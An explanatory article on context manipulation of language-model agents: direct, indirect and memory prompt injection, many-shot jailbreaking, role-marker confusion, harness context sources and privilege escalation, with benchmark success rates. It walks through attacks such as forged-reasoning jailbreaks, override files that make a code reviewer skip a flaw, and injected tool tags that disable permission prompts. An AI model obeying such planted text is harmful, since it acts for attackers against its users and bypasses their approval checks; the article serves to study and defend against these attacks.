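# Context manipulation: how an adversary can steer a language model through what it reads

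## What does a model see before it answers, and what counts as manipulating it?

Context manipulation is an attack on a system built around a large language model. The attacker changes part of the text the model receives before it responds, so that an output the attacker wants becomes more likely. The attacker doesn't need access to the model itself. It may be enough to own a web page that an assistant will read, or to email someone whose assistant sorts their inbox. The best-known form is prompt injection, where the added text contains instructions.

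### How a context comes together

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The context is everything in that sequence, whoever wrote it: the instructions, the request, retrieved documents, images where the model accepts them, and the model's own words so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context, which in current systems is hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens.

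The model keeps nothing between calls. Its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities) were set in training, and a conversation doesn't change them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so they have to send the full conversation with each request. The user sees one long exchange, but the model receives a series of separate calls, each usually with a longer text than the one before. It has access to the earlier turns only through that text. Developers may even write replies that Claude never gave and pass them in as history, according to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, a page of developer documentation.

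The harness is the software that prepares each call to the model. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the harnesses of 12 widely used agents, including the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code, and describes an agent as a model plus its harness. The two work in a loop. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model's output may name a tool, which is a function the harness can run, such as a web search or a payment. If it does, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

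In these systems, memory is mostly text on disk. The harness loads certain files into every new session, containing the user's standing preferences or a project's rules, and the model reads them along with everything else. Li and colleagues call any place the harness takes content from a "context source". Their list includes less obvious sources, such as descriptions of installed tools, a project's directory tree, and the notes programmers attach to recent code changes.

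Each piece of context also has a role, a label that indicates how much authority it carries. OpenAI uses five roles, which in descending order of authority are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google have similar hierarchies of four roles. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that roles exist because instructions from different parties can conflict, in which case the model should follow the one with more authority. But roles work only as well as the harness assigns them, and Li and colleagues found that the 12 harnesses did not assign them uniformly to content from different sources.

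### An example with two chair suppliers

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to recommend a supplier for forty chairs. The candidates are two invented companies, Alder and Birch. The assistant can read web pages and place orders. By the time it answers, its context contains five pieces of text, not counting the descriptions of its tools.

| Part of the context | Usual role | Intended author | Who else could have shaped it |
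|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: compare suppliers on price, warranty and delivery; place no order without approval | system or developer | The company that built the assistant | Normally nobody; in some products the user, through a configuration file |
| Request: recommend a supplier for forty chairs | user | The office manager | Anyone whose text she pasted into it |
| Memory note: this office wants a warranty of at least five years | differs between harnesses | The assistant, after an earlier conversation | Whoever wrote the material that the assistant read in that conversation |
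| Alder's product page | tool | Alder | Customers who post reviews, or anyone with access to the site |
| Birch's product page | tool | Birch | The same, for Birch's site |

The context grows over several calls. In the first, the model receives the system prompt, the note and the request, and outputs a command to fetch Alder's page. The harness fetches the page and sends everything again with the page added. The same happens with Birch's page, so the third call is the first to contain all five pieces. If the manager then writes "go ahead and draft the order", the harness makes a fourth call, which normally still includes both pages. A sentence on Birch's page could therefore influence the order as well as the recommendation.

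The last column of the table concerns provenance, the record of where a piece of context came from and who could have written it. This record is easily lost. The memory note looks like the assistant's own conclusion about the office, but it could be a line from a supplier's brochure that the assistant summarised last month. The model can't tell which unless the harness stored the origin with the note. Even the user's request can contain an attacker's text, because users paste from other sources. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions an exploit in which a website added extra text to whatever a visitor copied from it, so that the visitor unknowingly pasted the attack into the chatbot.

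Li and colleagues consider two kinds of outside attacker. A content attacker controls something the agent will read, as Birch controls its page. A component attacker publishes something the agent's owner will install, such as a "supplier comparison" skill (a file of instructions for one kind of task) on a public marketplace. They assume that the user, the vendor and the model's provider are all honest, and that the attacker has no access to the computer on which the agent runs.

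### Where the terms come from

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted for translation contained an instruction to disregard the model's directions, and the model complied. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that works because a program joins a user's text to its own commands in one string. He later credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining the term on 13 May that year, and Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) documents a private report of the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May. These accounts all assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection,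 in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve while working for someone else.

### A formal definition

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a paper of March 2025 that grew out of attacks on a cryptocurrency agent framework, put these attacks into one scheme and gave it the name context manipulation. They write the context at a given moment as

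c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompt, d is outside data such as search results or the replies of other services, k is fixed knowledge and h is the history of earlier interaction. The model is a function M that maps a context to a probability distribution over the possible sequences of actions, written P(a | c). An action can be a sentence in a reply, a call to a tool or a transfer of money. Once the agent has acted, the context changes: the new exchange joins h, and fresh results may join d.

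The adversary can insert a change δ into the context, and the familiar attacks differ in where they insert it. The size of δ is at most β, a limit that reflects how a real attacker can reach only part of what the model reads. The adversary chooses an action a′ outside the set of legitimate actions for the original context and tries to make P(a′ | c′) high, where c′ is the context after the change.

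- In direct prompt injection it goes into the prompt: c′ = (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h), where ⊕ stands for the insertion. An employee types a message meant to get the assistant to order chairs without the approval that the system prompt demands.
- In indirect prompt injection it goes into the outside data: c′ = (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h). Birch hides an instruction in its product page.
- In memory injection it goes into the history: c′ = (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ). The stored note about the office's preferences now names Birch as the approved supplier.

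Patlan and colleagues distinguish two routes to the last of these. An attacker can alter the note directly, given write access to the storage, or use a prompt injection in one conversation to get a false note saved for a later one. The second route requires much less access.

The scheme is coarse in places. None of the three cases involves k, although a malicious skill file seems to belong there, and the system prompt has no letter of its own. Other papers divide the context into more parts. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, treats retrieved documents, tool results, memory records, installed skills, tool descriptions and messages from other agents as separate surfaces for indirect injection. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) adds plan injection, which targets the list of steps that some web agents write before they begin and consult as they work. A plan probably belongs in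 h, since it is text the agent has saved for later use.

It is harder to say what the attack has to achieve. Patlan and colleagues require an action outside the legitimate set. Ordering chairs without approval is clearly such an action. Recommending Birch is not, on any natural reading, because Birch was one of the two options and a fair comparison might have favoured it. Yet if Birch doctored its page to get the recommendation, it has cheated the office manager. The criterion in *ARGUS* covers this case, because an attack succeeds when the agent's next action differs, in a way that matters to the task, from what it would have been without the injected text. This criterion is more useful for decisions among permitted options, and the broad sense of context manipulation follows it: an adversary's change to any part of the context, made to raise the probability of an output the adversary wants.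 Applying it requires establishing what the agent would have done otherwise, which is easy in an experiment and hard after the fact.

The two halves of the definition by Patlan and colleagues also don't quite match. The adversary tries to change a probability, but the formula has the agent take the single most probable sequence of actions (the arg max). *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting to tools, instead writes the action as a random draw from the distribution, a ~ M(· | c). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest context gives Alder a probability of 0.70 and Birch 0.30, and Birch's doctored page moves the split to 0.55 and 0.45. Alder still wins every time under the arg max rule, so the attack achieves nothing, but under the random draw Birch now wins 45 times in 100, up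 from 30. If the attack pushed Birch's probability past one half, Birch would win every run under arg max.

The random draw is the better general description because deployed systems often sample their outputs. The amount of randomness depends on a setting called temperature, which Birhan and colleagues set to zero in their main trials.

### Weights, break-ins and jailbreaks

The text a model reads can steer it by accident, although context manipulation by definition involves an adversary. In June 2024 Willison described a chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life in the voice of a witty gerbil. Its search step had retrieved the release notes of a program he maintains, which contained a sample prompt asking for a gerbil impression.

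Changing the context is also different from changing the model. Someone who poisons training data or edits the weights alters the function M, and the change remains for every later context. Birhan and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the attacker can modify neither the weights nor the fixed system instruction. Greshake and colleagues likened indirect injection to backdoor attacks on language models, but noted that injection takes less technical skill, costs less, and requires almost no control over the model or knowledge of it. For example, a chair supplier could inject text by editing its own web page in an afternoon.

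Ordinary software intrusion is harder to separate from context manipulation. Birhan and colleagues draw the line at what they call the observation boundary, which encloses whatever appears in the model's context. In one of their cases, a malicious server reported success while it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the machine. Only the report appeared in the model's context. In another, the attacker redirected the client's network connection to a different service. This worked with all nine models in the benchmark because the redirection happened at a level the models couldn't observe.

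The two kinds of attack can overlap. Altering a stored memory directly takes write access, which Patlan and colleagues say attackers usually get through careless permissions, a compromised system or an insider. The attacks Li and colleagues describe begin with planted text and, in some cases, end with the attacker's code running on the victim's computer. A workable test is whether the attack depends on the model reading the altered text. If it does, it is context manipulation, even if the attacker also breaks into a system before or afterward.

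In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model to break its own rules, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon. Because the attack goes through the prompt, Patlan and colleagues classify it as direct prompt injection. Willison objected to that usage in March 2024. He uses "prompt injection" only when an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model and can happen without any application. He granted that the two overlap, because many products keep some of their safety rules in a system prompt. Both are context manipulation in the broad sense used here, since both raise the probability of an output by changing what the model reads.

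His distinction still matters in practice to anyone buying protection. A filter trained on jailbreaks may well catch a request for a napalm recipe but let through an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Forwarding sales figures isn't forbidden, so the request is a problem only because of who wrote it.

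## Why can text anywhere in the context change the answer?

An employee who opens that email can check who sent it, and will treat a stranger's request differently from her manager's. A language model can't check the source separately, because it receives the sender's name, the body of the email, the user's request and the system prompt in the same sequence of tokens.

### How one token affects another

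The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between the vectors. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Magic Word?* that attention is the only component of the standard design where tokens exchange information to any significant degree.

Suppose the office manager's assistant has read both suppliers' pages and is about to output a name. Attention computes a query vector q for the latest token, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for every token so far. The weight on token j is

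weight on j = exp(q · kⱼ / √m) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √m)

where m is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and uses the total to update the latest token's vector. After the last layer, that vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

An exponential is never zero, so in this standard form every earlier token gets some weight, including each word on Birch's page. The formula contains no term for who wrote a token. Most tokens get a tiny weight and change nothing a user would notice. Training determines which ones get more. A model that answers questions about contracts has to give weight to a clause on page 40 when it is relevant, and the same ability lets a planted sentence on page 40 influence the answer.

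### Roles are a learned habit

Role labels are also part of the sequence. Software puts special marker tokens around each piece of context, and the model processes them along with everything else. Outsiders normally can't produce these markers, but they can write whatever they like between them.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how role markers came about. An early model given a simple sum might have replied with another sum, since lists of sums are common in its training text. Users learned to write "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced these words with special tokens and trained models to treat the text after each one differently. A model that obeys the user but treats a web page only as information is following a pattern it learned in that training.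 The pattern can be strong, but nothing in the model prevents text in the tool role from having the same effect as text in the user role.

Databases do have such a part, so the analogy that gave prompt injection its name can mislead. David C warns security professionals against relying on it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published on 8 December 2025. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value to go in the gap. If a visitor types a deletion command into a search box, the database looks for a supplier with that name and doesn't run the command.

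A language model can't separate instructions from data the way a database can. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence telling the system to approve the application. The developer thinks of the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. He thinks there may never be a complete fix like the one databases have.

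His premise about the architecture is right, but it doesn't settle how badly models confuse the two. A model can learn distinctions that its designers never built in. For example, nothing in the architecture separates French from English, and models rarely mix them up. But nobody gains much by disguising French as English, whereas an attacker gains a lot by making a web page read like a user's request. How well models have learned to tell roles apart despite such disguises has to be tested.

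### What the model registers as a role

Ye and colleagues tried to measure this inside the model. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal vectors which markers surrounded a token. The passages were identical across roles, so the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

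The researchers then applied the probe to 200 real conversations, using four open models. When they wrapped users' messages in tool markers, the probe still gave them a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool text. In one short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text. The wording influenced the probe's scores far more than the markers did.

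These readings also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing a request to send a secret file to an outside server. They ran 1,000 attempts, keeping the request the same but varying the text around it with 212 templates. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the request scored lowest as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest. Templates declaring that the request came from the user made up 24% of the templates but accounted for all of the top 5% of scores.

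Another of their attacks imitated the style of the model's own reasoning. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, it succeeded 17 to 52% of the time against three GPT-5 models and over 80% of the time against three other OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time against these models. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), but when the researchers had another model rephrase the forged reasoning in a different style, with the argument intact, success fell from 61% to 10%.

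Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representation. This goes somewhat further than their evidence. A probe of this type detects certain directions in the vectors, and information about the true marker may survive in others. In a similar web page test, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models, so something also helped the models resist them. The researchers attribute that resistance to memorised attack patterns, partly because other teams have succeeded with adaptive attacks. They probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work.

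Another team got mixed results when it tried to use role probes as detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports exploratory scores between 0.63 and 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on a Qwen and a Gemma model. It measured how much untrusted text in user messages resembled system text, so it isn't a direct replication. Still, a score of 0.63 is too low to build a filter on.

### Examples instead of commands

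Text can also change an answer without looking like an instruction. If a prompt contains several questions with their answers, a model tends to use the same format and tone in its next answer, and often to follow the same rule. This is called in-context learning, and it is one of the main reasons language models are useful, since a developer can show a model what to do in a few lines.

In the Anthropic study *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used this ability to get around models' safety training. They had a model without such training write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers, formatted these as an earlier dialogue between a user and the assistant, and added the question they wanted answered at the end. They sent all of this to the target model as a single prompt. Claude 2.0 refused after 5 such examples but complied consistently after 256. On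 a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for every model they tried, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The attack needed access to the developer interface because the consumer chat products didn't let users insert invented turns.

The effect grew so regularly that the researchers could fit a power law to it. With n examples,

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−α) + K

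The left side measures how far the model is from giving the harmful answer, and is zero when that answer is certain. C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly examples take effect, and K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. With invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example gives the harmful answer a probability of about 0.03%, 16 examples raise it to 14% and 256 to 61%. If further safety training doubles C, the probability at 256 examples drops to 37%, but an attacker can raise it back to 61% by using 1,024 examples. Only a lower α or a higher K would stop the attack at every length.

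In their experiments, safety training raised C but left α roughly unchanged. So did training on the attack itself, with up to ten examples per prompt. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions also followed power laws, which suggests that the attack uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it will be difficult to remove the vulnerability without damaging that useful ability. Text in the context can also weaken the attack. On one category of requests, warnings placed before and after a prompt of 205 examples cut the attack's success from 61% to 2%.

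These results describe models from 2023. Newer models seem to resist familiar jailbreaks much better, based on the success rates of at most 4% that Ye and colleagues took from OpenAI's reports on its own models. But those rates don't isolate many-shot prompts, and α could be unchanged even if the rate is low at one prompt length. Context windows have also grown far beyond the study's longest prompts, which had about 70,000 tokens.

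A supplier's web page is also a much weaker means of attack than a complete fake dialogue. Birch could publish a dozen sample comparisons that all end in its favour, but the model would read them as tool output, surrounded by other material. Anil and colleagues found that changing the format of the examples, such as swapping the user and assistant labels, changed C but not α. This suggests that the effect is somewhat robust to format, although they always controlled the whole prompt.

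### Does it matter where the text is, or how much surrounds it?

Most tests of prompt injection use short inputs. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) plants text in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It tests models on four tasks, each with a concrete goal for the attacker: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread.

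The researchers also counted how often a model met the attacker's goal when the document contained no planted text. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes whether or not the researchers added a plain instruction to approve. Without this baseline for comparison, the attack would seem to have a 27% success rate, even though it didn't raise the approval rate. The baselines for the other tasks were 8% or less across the eight models in the main test.

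The table shows, for each position, the share of 100 synthetic documents in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, met the attacker's goal. The attack was the strongest hand-written one, a message claiming to come from someone in charge, such as the chairs of the conference that would publish the paper.

| Task and attacker's goal | No planted text | Planted near the front | In the middle | Near the end |
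|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review: a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 | 3% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening: "qualified" | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary: include the attacker's link | 0% | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review: approve the change | 13% | 53% | 85% | 87% |

The attack worked from every position. Later positions worked better in three of the four tasks, but only in code review was the gap far larger than the sampling error, which Liu and colleagues put at up to about 10 percentage points either way. Moving the attack also changed the text around it, since papers began with an introduction and ended with a conclusion. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier legitimate instructions are less likely to override text that comes late. In a possibly related finding, Ye and colleagues' probe classified tokens less strongly as system text the further into the sequence they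 appeared, and inserting system markers made no difference.

Longer text did not weaken the attack either. With no defence in place, it succeeded 92% of the time when the model saw only a paper's abstract, 93% with two sections added and 98% with the full paper. For a version of the model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 0% to 2% and then 78%. However, the full-paper figure for each defence is identical to that defence's average over all four tasks, so the comparison probably mixes paper reviews with other work. In the benchmark's main results, the same defended model gave the attacker's rating to 100% of the full papers. Longer text therefore seems to make the attack more successful, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and Liu and colleagues say that they haven't identified the mechanism.

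Results on small open models only partly carry over to commercial models. A plain instruction in a résumé worked every time on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 12% of the time on GPT-4o and 18% on GPT-4.1, against baselines of 5% for both GPT models. The message from a supposed authority was less affected by the change of model. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, the newest commercial model in the study, and 98% on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, against baselines of 8% and 10%. So text deep inside a document can still steer a strong commercial model, but rates measured on an 8-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to how often this happens. The tests that varied position and length used only small models. The GPT models received the documents in the user role, which has more authority than tool output, so an agent that fetches the same text through a tool may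 behave differently.

### What the theory guarantees

Experiments can only show that particular texts work on particular models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out to prove something general. They treat a model's distribution over texts as a blend of two parts:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

P₋ produces some unwanted behaviour, P₊ doesn't, and w is the weight of P₋ before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training makes w small. A prompt s then changes the odds of P₋ according to Bayes' rule:

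new odds = w / (1 − w) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the odds in favour of P₋. If each sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than λ, on average, to log(P₋(s) / P₊(s)), the theorem guarantees that some prompt of (1/λ)(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋, where ε is the remaining gap. Because w appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. As an invented example, if w is one in a million and λ is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and after three sentences they are roughly 3 to 1 in favour of P₋. The guarantee still holds with a protective system prompt, but the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

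The theorem requires P₋ to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the prompt becomes, and to keep misbehaving whatever the prompt contains. These conditions are stricter than the common reading, which is that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a nonzero probability. That reading would cover every possible output, since a model gives every token at least some probability. A model that has learned to become cautious when a text starts to look like an attack might violate the second condition. One can always split a distribution into two parts, but it is an open question whether real models contain a part with these properties.

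Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B. They couldn't extract P₋ from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and sampled prompts from it. After reading about three sentences of these prompts, the original model began to behave like the copy, in line with their estimate. The attacker in this experiment could retrain the target model, which isn't possible with most commercial systems. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model produces.

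The many-shot results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. Under the theorem's conditions, the remaining resistance should shrink exponentially once the prompt is long enough, but these results follow a power law, which falls more slowly. Wolf and colleagues allow λ to decline as the prompt grows, which would slow the shrinking. The two studies used different models and behaviours, so this comparison is loose.

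Bhargava and colleagues borrow their framework from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a machine with an input signal. The text already in place is the state x₀, the added prompt u is the control signal, and the reachable set R(x₀) contains every output y that some choice of u would make the model produce. They exclude the trivial case in which the prompt supplies the output directly, and they have the model always pick the most probable token.

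To find out how large this set is, they took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most 10 tokens to place in front of them. On three pretrained models, the largest with 40 billion parameters, they could make the model output the word that actually came next at least 97% of the time. They could make it output any given one of the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely one. The paper also proves that controlling only part of a single attention unit's input can't make it produce certain outputs.

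Both results are about whether a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker also has to find it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues searched with an algorithm that uses the model's gradients, which an outsider attacking a commercial service doesn't have. The models they tested had no safety training to overcome. They also knew the rest of the text, could put their prompt in front of it, and needed only one token of output. Birch doesn't know the office manager's request or what Alder's page says, and its text arrives in the middle of the context. It also needs a recommendation or an order, which takes many tokens and possibly several calls.

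A real attacker may not need such prompts, though. Liu and colleagues also used a gradient-based search, with full access to Llama-3.1-8B, to find a string of tokens that would work across many documents. Attacks built on that string succeeded in 71% of the email summaries and 87% of the code reviews. The message from a supposed authority, which takes a few minutes to write and requires no access to the model, succeeded in 70% and 87%.

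## Through which channels can an outsider write into the context?

A message from a supposed authority has no effect until the harness puts it into the context. Li and colleagues traced the rules that determine what their 12 harnesses put in. Vendors often don't disclose these rules.

### How a working agent fills its context

When a programmer starts Claude Code in a folder managed by Git, the usual system for recording changes to code, the harness loads any files named CLAUDE.md, which contain standing instructions, from that folder and the folders above it, up to the edge of the project. It adds the name and short description of each installed skill. It also runs a few Git commands and puts the results in the system role, including the messages that programmers attached to the last five changes. All this happens before the programmer has asked for anything. If the agent later opens a file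 in another folder, the harness also loads any CLAUDE.md in that folder.

Li and colleagues describe each context source as a triple:

S = (s, ρ, σ)

Here s is the content, ρ is the role in which it enters the context, and σ is its scope, or how widely the harness uses it. Session scope covers a single run of the agent, project scope covers every run in the same project, and user scope covers every run from the same account on that computer, whatever the project. A web page the agent fetches normally has the tool role and session scope, so it's gone when the agent closes. An instruction file in the user's home folder has user scope and, in many harnesses, the system role.

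Many projects contain a file called AGENTS.md with instructions for coding agents. Codex loads it in the user role, while Cline, Kimi CLI and Qwen Code load it in the system role. Someone who edits the file therefore gains more authority over those three agents than over Codex.

### Two kinds of privilege escalation

An outsider's text usually starts with little authority and doesn't last long. Li and colleagues call it context privilege escalation when an attack gets such text into a source with a higher role or a wider scope.

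When the role rises, they call it message-role escalation. As a harmless example, suppose Birch's product page contains a request for the agent to write in the project's AGENTS.md that quoted prices should include delivery. The agent reads the page as tool output. If it writes the note, Codex will load that sentence in the user role the next time it starts, and Cline will load it in the system role. The model then receives the supplier's request as one of the project's own rules.

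In cross-scope escalation, an instruction from one project comes to apply to others. For example, a downloaded project might include a file with an instruction to use British spelling. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a built-in tool that can save notes for all of a user's projects, even if the user has confined the agent to a single folder. If the agent saves the spelling rule with this tool, the rule will apply to unrelated work long after the user deletes the download. A false note in an assistant's memory carries over to unrelated work in the same way.

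In the delivery example, the agent has to obey low-trust text once, when it writes the note, and escalation makes the consequences last. Other routes into the context don't require the agent to obey anything first, because the harness loads the text automatically. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline put a list of the project's file names into the context, and an attacker can write a sentence as a file name. Gemini CLI also searches up to 200 subfolders for instruction files, so it can load one that an attacker has hidden among build files along with the one the project's owner wrote. The model can still decline to follow such text, but the user may never learn that it was there.

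It's less clear how much a higher role helps the attacker, because role markers mattered little in the probe tests by Ye and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested whether agents followed an instruction from its new place, but didn't compare this with how often the agents would have followed it from its old one.

### The 16 attack vectors

Li and colleagues identified 16 attack vectors, which are features of a harness that an attacker can use for escalation. Seven, including the file names and buried instruction files described above, concern where the harness looks for content. Another seven concern its rules for choosing, replacing and reloading content, and the other two involve markup.

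Harnesses put tags around pieces of context, such as each skill's description. These tags are ordinary text, unlike the special tokens that mark roles, so an outsider can type them. An attacker can write a closing tag partway through a description, and the model may then mistake the rest of the description for the harness's own instructions.

Attackers can also exploit tags in the model's output. Cline finds tool calls by searching that output for certain tags. In one demonstration, a project maintainer asked Cline to check a bug report. He warned it that the report might contain injected instructions, and told it to print any it found instead of following them. The model recognised the attack and printed it as asked, but the text contained Cline's tool tags, so Cline treated it as a command and wrote the attacker's files to disk. One file contained instructions for the agent to accept the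 attacker's future contributions without scrutiny, and the other changed Cline's settings so that it would run commands without asking.

An attacker can also exploit the rules for choosing which files to load. If a project contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex loads it in place of AGENTS.md. Li and colleagues set up Codex to automatically review pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose to a project. One pull request added an override file telling Codex to skip a folder containing a flaw that would let website visitors run commands on the server. Codex found no problems and approved the change. When the researchers submitted the same code without the override file, Codex reported the flaw.

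### What the 282 sources show

To examine all 12 harnesses, the researchers built a tool that uses a language model to read each harness's source code and list its context sources. The tool listed 463 sources, filtered out 161, mainly because an attacker couldn't put free text in them, and failed to set up a test for another 20. For each of the rest, it planted a random string in the source, started the agent and intercepted the request to the model. If the string appeared in the request, the source was real, and the string's position showed the source's role. Three launches, two in one project and one in another, showed its scope. The tool verified 282 sources, between 15 and 41 per harness.

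Of these, 183 enter the context in the system role and only 30 as tool output. All but 27 last beyond the session. Li and colleagues call all 282 vulnerable, but the random string shows only that text placed in a source reaches the model, and their own tool placed it there. The largest group, with 97 sources, is settings in configuration files, which an outsider can't normally edit without first getting the agent to do it.

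In a further test of that step, the researchers paired each source with every source of higher role or wider scope in the same harness, which gave 1,761 possible paths. In the first run, they used the weaker source to tell the agent to copy a harmless instruction into the stronger one. They then deleted the original and started the agent again on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the instruction reached the stronger source on 1,315 paths, and the agent followed it on 1,034. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 followed it on 31 of 51 paths.

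Li and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, since a person could write more persuasive instructions than their template. But the figures could also be too high for real attacks. The copied instruction asked for something like a greeting in the reply, which a model has little reason to refuse. Some paths also begin in files that an outsider would still have to reach.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings. New versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline are meant to reduce the threat, so some of the routes described here may no longer work. The researchers also want vendors to publish a list of the sources each harness loads.

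### Who can write where, and what the user sees

Web pages and documents are the easiest channel to reach, because anyone can publish a page or send a file. The user typically sees only the agent's summary, and even someone who opens the page may miss text the browser doesn't display. A page can also give an attacker access to more powerful channels. In another demonstration, an artist asked Claude Code to build her a website like one she admired. The agent downloaded that site's source files, and when it opened one, the harness loaded a skill hidden in the same archive.

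Code repositories are almost as open. Anyone can propose a change to most public projects, and a contributor to a popular library can reach everybody who uses it. Code comments, file names and the messages attached to changes may enter an agent's context. A careful reviewer can read them, but it takes effort. In one case, GitHub's default view cut off a long message just before the malicious part, so a reviewer would have had to expand the message to see that part.

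Tool names and descriptions come from the tool's developer, who can publish on a public marketplace. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write descriptions that make an agent choose a tool and pass it private context, such as the conversation so far or the list of other installed tools. The descriptions can work without an open command by presenting the tool as a normal first step and the private context as necessary for a correct result. A user who checked such a description before installing the tool would probably take it for ordinary documentation. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's requests or which model the victim's agent uses.

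Skills usually come from the same kind of marketplace. The user can read a skill file but may not know it's there, since OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, can find and install skills on their own. Seven of the 12 harnesses put skill names and descriptions in their highest role. The full text enters the context only when the agent decides to use the skill. Claude Code then also runs any commands the skill's author has marked for execution and inserts their output into the text. This is how the archive in the artist's case ran the attacker's code on her computer.

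Another agent can pass on an attacker's text too. Li and colleagues describe a maintainer who used Claude Code and a second coding agent, Aider, on the same project. An attacker's message in the project's history, disguised as a formatting rule, led Claude Code to add a comment at the top of some files. Aider was watching those files for comments with a special mark, which it treats as requests from the user. The new comment had that mark and contained an instruction to change Claude Code's settings. Aider made the change, which let Claude Code run certain commands without asking for permission. All the maintainer could see in those files was an odd comment line. This is a single demonstration, with no reported success rate.

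The client is the part of the harness that communicates with tool servers, and the transport is the connection between the client and those servers. An attacker needs a flaw in the client software or some control over the network to interfere with either one. The user sees an ordinary conversation, and the model may not receive any sign of the attack either.

### Steering the model or compromising the system beneath it

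The COPEX benchmark by Birhan and colleagues sorts 25 types of attack by the surface where the attacker's influence first enters. It keeps the harness, tools and tasks fixed and changes only the model. The researchers tested nine models on five scenarios per attack type, with three runs each, and attacks succeeded in 64.4% of the 3,375 trials.

| Entry surface | What the attacker controls | Mean share of trials in which the attack succeeded | Lowest and highest attack type |
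|---|---|---|---|
| Model or agent | The task text and other material supplied with it | 58.3% | 37.8% and 90.4% |
| Client | How the client interprets messages and assembles context | 67.7% | 43.0% and 100% |
| Server or tool | Tool descriptions, tool responses and the server's behaviour | 62.5% | 0.7% and 94.8% |
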